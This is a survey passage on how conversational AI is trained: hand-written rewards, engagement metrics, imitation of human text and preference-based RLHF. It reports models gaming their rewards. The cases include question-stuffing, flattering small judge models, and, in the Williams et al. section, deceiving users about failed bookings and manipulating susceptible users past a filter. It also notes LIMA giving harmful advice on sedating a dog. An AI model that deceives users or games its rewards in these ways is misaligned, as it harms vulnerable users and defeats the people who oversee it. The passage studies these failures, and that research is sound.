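- **Information flow.** The network represents each turn as a list of numbers, and the reward is −log(cosine similarity) between a speaker's turn and that speaker's previous one. An exact repetition has a similarity of 1 and earns 0. A similarity of 0.2 earns 1.6.
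- **Coherence.** This is the log probability per word of the turn given the two turns before it, plus the log probability per word of the preceding turn given this one. The second part counts against replies that would fit anywhere, since nobody could guess the question from the answer "I don't know".

The weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Two copies of the policy then held conversations of up to five turns, starting from lines in film subtitles. Training raised the total reward over the rest of the conversation, so a turn could be credited for its effect on later turns.

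The new system's simulated conversations averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 2.7 for plain imitation and 3.4 for a model trained on the coherence term alone. This somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, because a conversation counted as over when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases, and the reward had trained the new system to avoid provoking such phrases. The human comparisons are better evidence. Judges saw 200 pairs of five-turn conversations and preferred the new system's in 72 percent of cases and the coherence-only model's in 12 percent. The coherence-only model scored higher on BLEU.

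For single replies, however, the new system won 40 percent of comparisons and lost 36 percent, not a significant difference. The judges found its replies much easier to answer, and the policy had learned to end many of its turns with a question. It also changed the subject at times, and some conversations repeated in longer cycles. In one, the two copies kept alternating between asking each other's name and asking each other's age. The information-flow term compares only a speaker's consecutive turns, so it does not penalize a speaker who alternates between two questions.

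An engineer could extend that term to cover earlier turns, but the next fault would need another repair. Li and colleagues did not think such repairs would produce an adequate reward. They wrote that the fundamental problem is that a manually defined reward cannot cover the crucial aspects of an ideal conversation, and that the system should ideally receive its rewards from people.

### Scoring how users react

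Natasha Jaques and her colleagues at MIT still used formulas to compute rewards, but based them partly on what users wrote back, on the theory that people show when they are enjoying a conversation without being asked. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how they put more than 40 dialogue models on a public website and collected 46,061 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. After they removed profanity and invalid messages, 45,179 pairs remained.

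The researchers wrote 30 candidate measures and checked them against users' up and down votes on replies. Several plausible ones failed. Conversation length, for example, was no greater for replies that users had voted up. The researchers kept eight measures and combined them in a weighted sum. Two measured sentiment and laughter in the user's answer. For sentiment, they used a network that predicts which emojis would go with a text and gave each emoji a positive or negative weight. For laughter, they counted strings such as "ha" and "lol". Two more measured how similar the program's reply was to the user's message, in words and in meaning. The other four depended only on what the program wrote, and rewarded positive sentiment, questions, and the avoidance of two kinds of repetition.

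The programs learned only from the recorded conversations, so that the team could test them before releasing them to users. This makes reinforcement learning harder. The method, Q-learning, estimates the future reward for each of 20,000 possible next words and favours the word with the highest estimate. For words that rarely occur in the records, the estimates are little better than guesses. If ten such words are really worth 1 each and the guesses range from 0 to 2, the program picks the word it overrates most, and it can't correct the estimate by trying the word in a conversation.

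The reward for questions clearly led to reward hacking under plain Q-learning. The formula gave half a point each for a question word and a question mark. The program asked a question in every turn and filled each turn to the maximum of 30 words or word fragments. It asked users "where did you get??" and "where did you say to me?", each of which earns the full point. Users rated its quality 1.3 out of 7.

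Adding a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model's word probabilities, made the sentences plausible again. The program became cheerful and polite, and users responded with more positive sentiment and more laughter, but they did not think it was better. Eighty paid raters talked to each program for at least six turns and scored it from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The starting model, which was trained without rewards, received a total of 16.0, compared with 12.2 and 11.3 for the two versions with the KL penalty. The version that scored 11.3 drew the most positive reactions.

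The team also trained one program on each reward by itself.

| Reward | Quality (1 to 7) | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Less repetition by the program | 2.48 | 15.48 |
| Words in common with the user's message | 2.58 | 14.60 |
| Users' votes | 2.53 | 14.53 |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 2.60 | 14.40 |
| Laughter from the user | 2.53 | 14.28 |
| Questions by the program | 2.43 | 14.05 |
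| Meaning similar to the user's message | 2.05 | 12.85 |
| Positive sentiment from the program | 1.90 | 12.05 |
| Eight rewards together, same training method | 1.98 | 11.30 |
| Starting model | 2.65 | 16.03 |

The margins of error are about 0.5 for quality and 2 for the total, so most of the ranking in this table could be due to chance. Jaques and colleagues emphasise that the reward based on users' sentiment did best on quality and beat the one based on votes, which users cast too rarely to provide a good signal. They acknowledge that no set of rewards improved on the starting model's ratings. They suggest this is because the rewards leave out much of what makes a conversation good, and because, with so little data, the programs settled on a narrow range of replies that users had liked before.

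The last two rows fit poorly with the idea that partial measures add up, since the combined reward did worse than each single reward. That result did not appear in the team's earlier study, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues' *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), which used 14,232 exchanges and 90 raters. Its rewards also included the length of users' answers and of the conversation. The program trained on the combined rewards scored 14.7 in total, and those trained on single rewards scored between 12.4 and 15.4, with sentiment again the best. A program that learned only to make users write more scored 13.7, and one that learned only to prolong the conversation scored 13.6. The starting model scored 18.6, according to ratings the team published in 2020.

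These networks had under 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than today's large language models, which would be unlikely to produce such broken questions. But better grammar would not make the reward for questions a better measure, because a fluent model can ask a sensible question in every turn whether or not the user wants one.

### Long conversations and return visits

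Companies with millions of users can also count what those users do. Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion with which people would form long-term emotional bonds. Its designers measured success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges before the user stops. According to Zhou and colleagues, XiaoIce averaged 23, more than other chatbots or conversations between people.

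A program can stretch a conversation by answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", and earlier studies had found that this works for a while. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged conversation length over millions of users and periods of one to six months. They argue that users soon tire of a program that gives bland answers, so the trick fails in the long run. Helping someone book a ticket quickly shortens that session but may bring the user back.

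Even when averaged over a long period, session length can rise because users with short sessions leave. If half the users have sessions of 10 turns and the other half have sessions of 30, the average is 20. If everyone in the first half stops using the program, the average rises to 30. The designers also counted active users, which would reveal the loss, but someone still has to decide how many lost users a longer session is worth.

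The XiaoIce team also cared about users' wellbeing, which the number they were trying to raise did not measure. The longest text conversation on record ran for 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. To protect users' health, Microsoft introduced a timeout after 30 minutes, and XiaoIce could suggest going to bed to someone who started a long conversation at two in the morning. Both measures lower the number. Zhou and colleagues also worried that users might become addicted, and asked whether a user should stay in control if she was cutting herself off from everyone else.

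"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" describes, as an example of success, a man who after about two months went to XiaoIce first whenhe wanted to talk to someone. The number of conversation turns would be just as high for a grieving user who had stopped talking to her friends.

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, friends and mentors, used data on user behaviour to choose each reply. Irvine and colleagues started from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it dull. They then trained a reward model on labels from user behaviour rather than preference comparisons. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote anything back. Other versions used star ratings or whether the user pressed the button for a different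 reply. When a user sent a message, GPT-J generated several candidate replies, four in the first experiments, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

The company tested this by randomly assigning users to the app with or without the reward model. The reward model made conversations up to 70 percent longer. In a further test with at least 10,000 new users in each group, over 30 percent more users were still using the app after the same period with the reward model than without it. A small reward model trained on 24 million replies lengthened conversations by about 50 percent, and the gains from adding more data had not levelled off.

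The company used conversation length as a proxy for retention, which takes 30 days to measure, and could check length against retention, as the Gran Turismo engineers could check progress against lap time. This is a respectable method for an entertainment app, because people who come back of their own accord for a month are probably being entertained. The evidence is weaker for anything beyond entertainment. Jaques and colleagues had found no link between a conversation's length and the replies that users voted for, and neither company reports whether its users were better off.

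### Training on users' approval

Chai's method could only pick from replies that GPT-J was already likely to write. Training the model itself on users' feedback can change its replies much more. Williams and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They simulated users with another language model because running the experiment on real users would have been unethical. The model was rewarded for the user's approval in settings that resembled ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as talking through personal problems or booking a trip.

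The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When a booking failed, a model would tell the user it had succeeded, because the user gave feedback before finding out. In conversations about personal problems, models encouraged harmful habits in users who were receptive to it.

The models also learned to tell users apart. In one experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, and the trained model manipulated those users while treating the others properly. This would hardly change an average over all users. A company that checked 100 random conversations from such a population would expect to find two with susceptible users, but about 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰) it would find none.

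Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into the process, so that the model also practised declining harmful requests. They also used a second language model to filter out problematic conversations before training. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler manipulation that the filter let through.

The researchers wrote the susceptible users as characters who reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training does if such people exist, but not how common they are. Approval from real users has caused similar but milder problems. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

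### Rewards from consequences

Some researchers attribute these failures to measuring too early, since a user's next message or a thumbs-up at the end of a chat comes before anyone knows whether the conversation did any good. They now argue that developers should measure what happens after the conversation.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this within the conversation. They argue that scoring each reply on its own teaches models to answer at once, even when the request is vague and a question would serve the user better. Their method has a simulated user continue the conversation several times after a candidate reply, then gives the reply the average score of the resulting conversations. If an immediate draft leads to final scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it gets 0.5. If a clarifying question leads to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it gets 0.7, although the question itself gave the user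 nothing they could use. Jaques and colleagues rewarded their program for every question, whereas this method rewards a question only if it improves the conversation.

The score for a whole conversation combines success at the task, a model judge's rating of how well the program interacted, and a deduction for length. For mathematics and code, software can check success directly. For writing, the simulated user works toward an existing article, and success is measured as the BLEU score between that article and the document the conversation produces. BLEU suits this task better than chat because the conversation is meant to produce one particular text.

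On average, the trained models did 18.5 percent better at the tasks than the baselines. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time. This is better evidence than the simulations alone, because the real users had not been part of the training. But the method depends on a goal that exists before the conversation starts, which the researchers could supply by choosing a finished article. People who ask for help with a decision or a loss often don't have such a goal, because they are still trying to find out what they want.

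David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to rewards from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. They argue that a system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They want rewards to come from the world, which can include a person's opinion of a cake recipe if that person has baked and eaten the cake.

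Silver and Sutton's proposal also addresses the complaint that no single measurement suits everyone. The reward could be computed from heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, and from exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. A network would choose and combine the signals to fit the user's stated goal, and occasional feedback from the user would correct the combination. Silver and Sutton present this as a direction for research and report no experiment with it in conversation.

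Much of what they list can be measured: whether a booking exists, what grade a student got, how long someone slept, whether a repaired program runs. It is harder to know what the conversation contributed, since the student might have passed anyway. Random assignment, as in Chai's tests, makes it possible to estimate the average effect. Suppose that half of all users reach some goal within a month, and a developer wants to detect a two-percentage-point improvement between two versions of a system. By the usual statistical standards, this takes about 9,800 users per version. A large company has enough users for such a test when choosing between two finished versions. But training has to compare many thousands of individual replies, and an outcome a month later gives almost no information about which of them helped.

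Other outcomes, such as whether a person feels consoled or understands a friend better, can be learned only from the user's own account, which the system may have influenced. Having someone else ask the user later reduces that influence but does not remove it. Larger samples do not remove it either, and they do not resolve conflicts between outcomes. If users of one version report feeling calmer and users of another see their friends more often, the developer can measure both effects exactly and still have to decide which version is better.

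## The view that human text can serve as the objective

A developer who cannot say which of two conversations is better can still collect conversations that people have had. Imitation trains a model to give high probability to what those people wrote. The target is the next word in the text, so nobody has to define a good reply or score one.

### The next-token objective

Tokens are the words and fragments of words whose probabilities a language model computes. Training adjusts the network to make this sum over the text as large as possible:

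log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The bar means "given". The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the highest possible score is 0, which a model would get if it predicted every token with certainty.

Suppose the training text includes a message to a grieving friend that begins "I'm so sorry for your", and the model gives "loss" a probability of 0.60 as the next word and "trouble" 0.01. If the writer's next word was "loss", this position adds log 0.60, or −0.51, to the sum. If it was "trouble", the position adds log 0.01, or −4.61. When the word is "loss", training adjusts the network to make "loss" more probable here and the alternatives less probable. If the probability of "loss" rises to 0.75, the position adds −0.29 instead.

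The objective rewards probabilities that match how often people write each continuation, regardless of whether the continuation is kind or useful. If 60 of 100 writers continue with "loss" and 40 with something else, a model that gives "loss" a probability of 0.9 scores 60 × log 0.9 + 40 × log 0.1, or −98.4. A model that gives it 0.6 scores −67.3, which is the maximum.

Developers apply this formula in two stages. In pretraining, they use very large collections of text that people wrote for their own reasons. In supervised fine-tuning, they use a much smaller set of prompts with replies that somebody chose or wrote as good examples. The fine-tuning set thus contains a judgement of quality, in the form of examples rather than a number.

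### The case for imitation

Predicting text meets most of the conditions that make lap time a usable objective. The next token is already recorded, a program can compute its log probability exactly, and training can return to the same passage any number of times. The model also cannot influence the passage's author, who may have written it years earlier, whereas a system rewarded for Ruth's ratings can influence Ruth. A model can memorise its training text, but developers can detect this by testing the model on text they held back.

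The training signal is also plentiful, since a text of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand targets.

The main attraction of human text is that it reflects norms nobody has listed. People who write to the bereaved rarely open with the rules on bereavement leave, and a model that predicts their messages well has to reflect that. Vinyals and Le (2015) gave an early demonstration in *A Neural Conversational Model*. They trained one network on helpdesk chats and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, without writing rules for the behaviour that resulted. The helpdesk model led a user through a problem with remote access until it was fixed. The subtitle model referred to Cleopatra as "she" and the footballer Messi as "he", and it repeated back a name the user had just given. It also made factual errors, such as answering that a spider has three legs.

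### Meena: better prediction, better ratings

The strongest evidence that models that predict text better also converse better came from Google's chatbot Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes how they trained a network of 2.6 billion parameters on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, using only the next-token objective. They measured its predictions by perplexity, the exponential of minus the average log probability per token. The best version reached 10.2 on held-out text, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

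Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of other remarks. The score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time and was never specific, so it scored 35 percent.

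Across versions of Meena that differed in size, design and training time, perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in this score when raters chatted freely (R² = 0.93), and for 94 percent on a fixed set of prompts. This close correlation surprised the team because BLEU had matched human ratings poorly. The best version scored 72 percent in free chat, compared with 86 percent for people.

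All of these versions learned from the same collection of text, however, and Adiwardana and colleagues did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. They also acknowledge that their two questions leave out empathy. XiaoIce scored only 31 percent, although the volunteers who talked to it reported that it showed empathy and personality. Nor did prediction remove every fault. About a third of the free conversations with the best version contained repetitions towards the end, and the engineers wrote a rule to filter these out, which raised the score from 74 to 79 percent. (Better sampling had already added 2 points.)

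### LIMA: a thousand chosen replies

Meena imitated whatever people had posted, except for messages its engineers filtered out. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a pretrained model could perform after fine-tuning on a small set of good examples. They fine-tuned LLaMa, a 65-billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They took 750 from question-and-answer forums, a how-to site and a forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no reinforcement learning or preference comparisons.

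Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other systems as they stood in April 2023. They rated LIMA's reply as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard, and 65 percent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's reply in the remaining 57 percent of its comparisons.

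Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. Their test of conversation fits the hypothesis well. None of the 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training set, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse, so LIMA had probably already learned most of what it needed.

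One observation from the same project conflicts with Meena's. As fine-tuning went on, LIMA's perplexity on held-out forum answers rose, meaning it predicted them less well, yet ChatGPT rated its replies more highly. The team chose the final version by reading its replies to 50 prompts. Perhaps prediction is a good guide to quality while a model is still learning to make sense, but a poor one once its replies all make sense.

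### Later tests of LIMA's claim

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the superficial alignment hypothesis as a dominant perspective, but tests on tasks with checkable answers have narrowed it. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7 percent of test problems and the second 46.5 percent. When they trained models on more examples, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling.

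They also had GPT-4o compare the two copies' answers, using the instructions from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA-style answer on 84.4 percent of the mathematics problems and the answer from the more accurate copy on 0.24 percent. LIMA's main results came from human judges, who may be harder to mislead than GPT-4o. Still, LIMA's case rested on preferences between replies, which can reflect style more than content.

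Other work divides the abilities in a similar way. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), surface changes alone eliminated toxic output from a base model but raised its score on school mathematics to only 14 percent, still below the fully trained model's score. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that in a 1-billion-parameter model, a little fine-tuning taught the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

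Part of the dispute is about what "knowledge" and "abilities" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length:

C(T at level δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that, given the model θ, scores at least δ on task T

The program's length includes any training examples, changes to the network or prompt it may contain. If a task needs a very long program without the model and a short one with it, the model already contained most of the information. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the team built programs and used their lengths as upper limits. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one small photograph, was enough for strong results. But when the model had only been pretrained, reaching the best results usually took megabytes or gigabytes.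 After further training, much shorter programs were enough to reach them.

On this account, pretraining supplies the ability and later training makes it far easier to elicit, so each side of the dispute is partly right. The three tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions. The definition requires a scoring function for the task, and consoling Ruth has none, so nobody can apply the definition there without first supplying one.

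### Whether prediction captures the purpose of talking

Vinyals and Le were the first to doubt their own method, writing that their model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They argued that people talk to exchange information and achieve longer-term goals, which predicting the next step does not capture. They also found that the model lacked a consistent personality. The subtitle model said it was a lawyer when asked for its job and a doctor when asked what it did, both of which are answers that film characters give.

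A defender of imitation can reply that a model must understand people's purposes to predict their text well enough. To predict what Ruth's closest friend will write next, a model would have to represent what the friend is trying to do for her. Learning to predict text should also make a model more consistent, since people rarely change profession mid-conversation. Meena offers some support for this. Contradictions within a reply, such as "I like pizza, but I don't like it", were common in the versions with worse perplexity and much rarer in the version with the best perplexity.

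Using human text as the objective answers the complaint about consistency better than the one about purpose. A model that predicts the text perfectly has learned the purposes of the people who wrote it, which may not be the developer's. LIMA took no training replies from Reddit's general question forum because the most popular answers there tend to be jokes. A model that predicted those answers perfectly would tend to joke when Ruth needed help.

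### Why the likeliest reply is often dull

Jiwei Li and several of the same colleagues had traced the overuse of "I don't know" to the imitation objective a year before they tried to prevent it with hand-written rewards. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), they trained a network on film subtitles and listed its likeliest replies. The top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log probability of −0.79 per token, while "Twenty-five" was far down the list at −1.64. Only 0.45 percent of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but four stock phrases, including that one, made up 32 percent of the network's output.

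Specific answers are individually less likely than a generic one because the probability is split among them. Suppose that 100 people are asked their age, and 10 say "I don't know" while the other 90 give 45 different ages, two people for each. The most likely single reply is "I don't know", at 10 percent compared with 2 percent for each age.

Li and colleagues proposed to subtract a share of the reply's general popularity:

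score = log p(reply | message) − λ × log p(reply)

Let λ be 0.5, and suppose that "I don't know" makes up 5 percent of all replies and "twenty-five" 0.01 percent. Then "I don't know" scores log 0.10 − 0.5 × log 0.05, or −0.80, and "twenty-five" scores log 0.02 − 0.5 × log 0.0001, or 0.69. This version also favoured ungrammatical replies because they are rare, so the researchers applied the penalty only to the first few words. Another version had the network produce a list of likely replies and reordered it by how well each reply predicted the message. Judges preferred that version to the ordinary network by a modest but statistically significant margin. However, they had been told to favour specific replies, which the method was designed to produce.

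The objective may not be to blame for dull replies. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey, argues that an objective that counts only one true next token cannot capture the diversity of conversation, but this seems too strong. Over many similar messages, the objective rewards a model for spreading its probability over 45 ages, as the people did. Replies become dull when a program then picks the single likeliest one. If it instead draws replies at random according to their probabilities, nine in ten will state an age.

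Meena's engineers used this approach, drawing 20 replies at random and keeping the most probable of them. When they searched directly for the most probable answer to "Why do you like the ocean?", they got "Why don't you like the ocean?" and several versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love it." Random draws produced replies about snorkelling and studying marine biology, which the model scored much lower. Li and colleagues had considered random draws but thought it better to find a proper objective than to add noise to an inadequate one. Developers have since mostly used random draws, but Li and colleagues were right in one respect, because probability is an inadequate objective if the most probable reply is not the one the developer wants.

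### Likely text and good text

Even a program that imitated people perfectly would reproduce their faults. In the Meena study, people's remarks were specific 75 percent of the time, so a program that matched them would be vague in a quarter of its turns. It would also send the bereaved the same clichés that people do, about as often.

Some sentences that are fine for a person to write are bad for a program to write. In one of LIMA's test prompts, a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. LIMA answered that it had used a sedating medicine to quiet dogs before, and gave guidelines. A person could plausibly have posted this on a forum, but LIMA's claim of experience is false, and a careful person would not have helped. The training set included 13 examples of declining such requests. LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6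 of the 10 with malicious intent.

The formula also does not account for how much an error matters. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the word a person wrote and 0.1 to one alternative, it scores −0.11 whether the alternative is a harmless synonym or a word that reverses medical advice.

Developers can reduce all these problems by choosing which text to train on. Meena's engineers removed messages that a classifier flagged as offensive, and the LIMA team filtered forum answers by votes, length and style. When developers train by imitation, they don't have to write a formula for what is good, but they still have to decide what is good when they select the examples.

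### Imitating people or pleasing a judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared imitation directly with training on a score. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to produce the next turn in everyday conversations. They took 76,052 training examples from DailyDialog, a collection of over 11,000 short written dialogues about subjects such as work and school.

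The four training conditions differed in two ways. The reward came either from a model judge or from the log probability of the reply the person actually gave, and the model either answered at once or wrote out some reasoning first. The judge, another copy of the same small model, compared each generated reply with the human one and gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including the same information. For each conversation, the model produced 16 replies, and training made those with above-average rewards more probable.

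Log-probability training without reasoning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With reasoning it is harder, because many different thoughts z could come between the conversation x and the human reply y. The team therefore maximised a lower bound:

log p(y | x) ≥ average over z of log p(y | x, z)

Suppose the model is equally likely to produce two thoughts, and that the human reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The reply's overall probability is 0.25, and the logarithm of that is −1.39. The average of the two logarithms is −1.61, which is lower, as the bound requires. Training raises this average in two ways, neither of which requires anyone to specify what good reasoning about a conversation looks like. It makes the human reply more probable after each thought, and it makes the first thought more common because the reply is more probable after it than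 on average.

Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real human replies, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the more natural and appropriate reply or declared a tie. If they could not tell a model's replies from human ones, the model would win about half the time.

| Training | Mean log probability of the human reply | Win rate against the human reply |
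|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Log probability, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Model judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Model judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

If these are averages per token, the best model gave the human's words a typical probability of 29 percent, the original model 3 percent, and the worst about 1 in 27,000. Judge training raised the reward to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, but the replies grew long, over-polite and repetitive. Some offered several possible replies in parentheses, and others copied earlier turns word for word. When the team added a reward based on length, the model learned other ways to exploit the judge. Reasoning improved the model trained to predict people's words, but it made the judge-trained model better at exploiting its judge.

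The first column favours the two imitation methods because they were trained to maximise the quantity it reports. The win rates are more independent evidence, and they clearly show that judge training failed. With 100 conversations each, the 2.5-point difference between the two imitation methods could easily be chance. However, the researchers report that the reasoning model handled some social situations better. In one dialogue about a child with a rash, the reasoning model had the mother offer to call the doctor and stay at home, whereas the fine-tuned model told the child to go to the doctor.

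The judge was also weak. Gandhi and colleagues found that the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model that they could not afford to use in training. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to fool a judge of its own size. It does not establish how well stronger judges resist reward hacking, or whether the methods would rank the same way in models as large as those behind today's commercial assistants or in conversations longer than DailyDialog's, which average seven or eight turns.

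The goal limits what the result means for dialogue systems, because the annotators compared each reply with what a person had said, and nobody asked whether it helped. The original model had been trained as an assistant, so it may have lost some comparisons by sounding like one. In another dialogue, a speaker hoped that a runaway cat would return, and the best model replied that it was sorry and had a very cute cat too. The researchers cite this as a sign of empathy, which it might be if a person said it, but an assistant would be making a false statement to someone who is upset. The next-token objective doesn't discourage such replies, because people with cats say these things. To discourage them, developers have to mark some likely replies as worse than others, and most now do so by training on preference comparisons after imitation.

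## The view that people can judge what nobody can write down

Most people who read the sympathetic, practical and flattering replies could say which one they would send to Ruth, but many could not have written it, and few could state the rule behind their choice. Training on preference comparisons relies on judging replies being easier than writing them or stating such a rule. A formula has to cover every conversation in advance, and a demonstration has to be as good as the replies the developer hopes to get. A comparison only requires someone to read two replies and pick one, much as the GT Sophy committee picked among trained cars by watching videos.

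Comparisons can also correct a fault of imitation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to state it as fact in half of its answers. Imitation rewards the model for matching the share of people who believe it. Someone who compares a true answer with one that repeats the misconception can prefer the true one, provided they know which is true.

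### Why researchers turned to comparisons

The difficulty of writing objectives was an explicit motive for training on human preferences from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote that many tasks have goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". To train a robot to scramble an egg, for example, an engineer would have to define how to measure success from the robot's sensor readings. Demonstrations do not always help, because a person cannot easily show a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. The team wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it.

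In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues extended the method to pretrained language models. They had in mind tasks where good example texts are scarce and "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues chose dialogue for a similar reason. They expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

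Another motive was to reduce cost. A reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to score all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict people's judgements and used it for most of the scoring, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did. For one Atari video game, they estimated that about five hours of labelling cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing cost $25. They also wanted people without technical training to be able to teach a system, and hoped the method would reduce the risk of systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend.

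A developer could instead ask people for scores out of ten, but people score less consistently than they compare. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in early trials, and their tests with simulated judges suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores. Christiano and colleagues found that a network learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores on simulated robot tasks, partly because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

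### From two replies to a score

The full method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually has four steps.

1. The current model writes two or more replies to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict such choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

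The developer can then repeat the cycle with replies from the improved policy.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, since scoring a reply also requires understanding the text. Developers replace the layer that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a complete reply.

People supply choices, however, and no numbers, so developers need a formula that connects the two. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

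P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the sympathetic reply scores 1.2 and the flattering reply 0.2, the difference is 1. The formula predicts that people will prefer the sympathetic reply with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and according to Bai and colleagues, a score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

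The percentage depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73 percent. A single score therefore has no meaning until the developer fixes a zero point. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted their scores so that replies written by people averaged zero.

To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for the largest value into a search for the smallest:

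loss = −Σ log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, a person's choice adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss if they pick the sympathetic reply, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the flattering one. Training then shifts the two scores to make that choice more probable, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other reply. In this example, the surprising choice therefore moves the scores almost three times as much as the expected one (0.73 compared with 0.27).

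If 100 people compare the two replies and 73 pick the sympathetic one, the loss is lowest when the difference in scores is log(73/27), or 1.0. This difference reflects how reliably people prefer one reply to the other, which can differ from how much better that reply is. If 95 people in 100 prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, the best-fitting difference is log(95/5), or 2.9. If only 73 in 100 prefer a safe reply to one with dangerous advice, because the rest don't notice the danger, the difference is 1.0, although the dangerous advice matters far more than the spelling mistake.

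When everyone picks the same reply, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so the gap can grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted probability of either choice then cannot exceed 95 percent, however large the gap.

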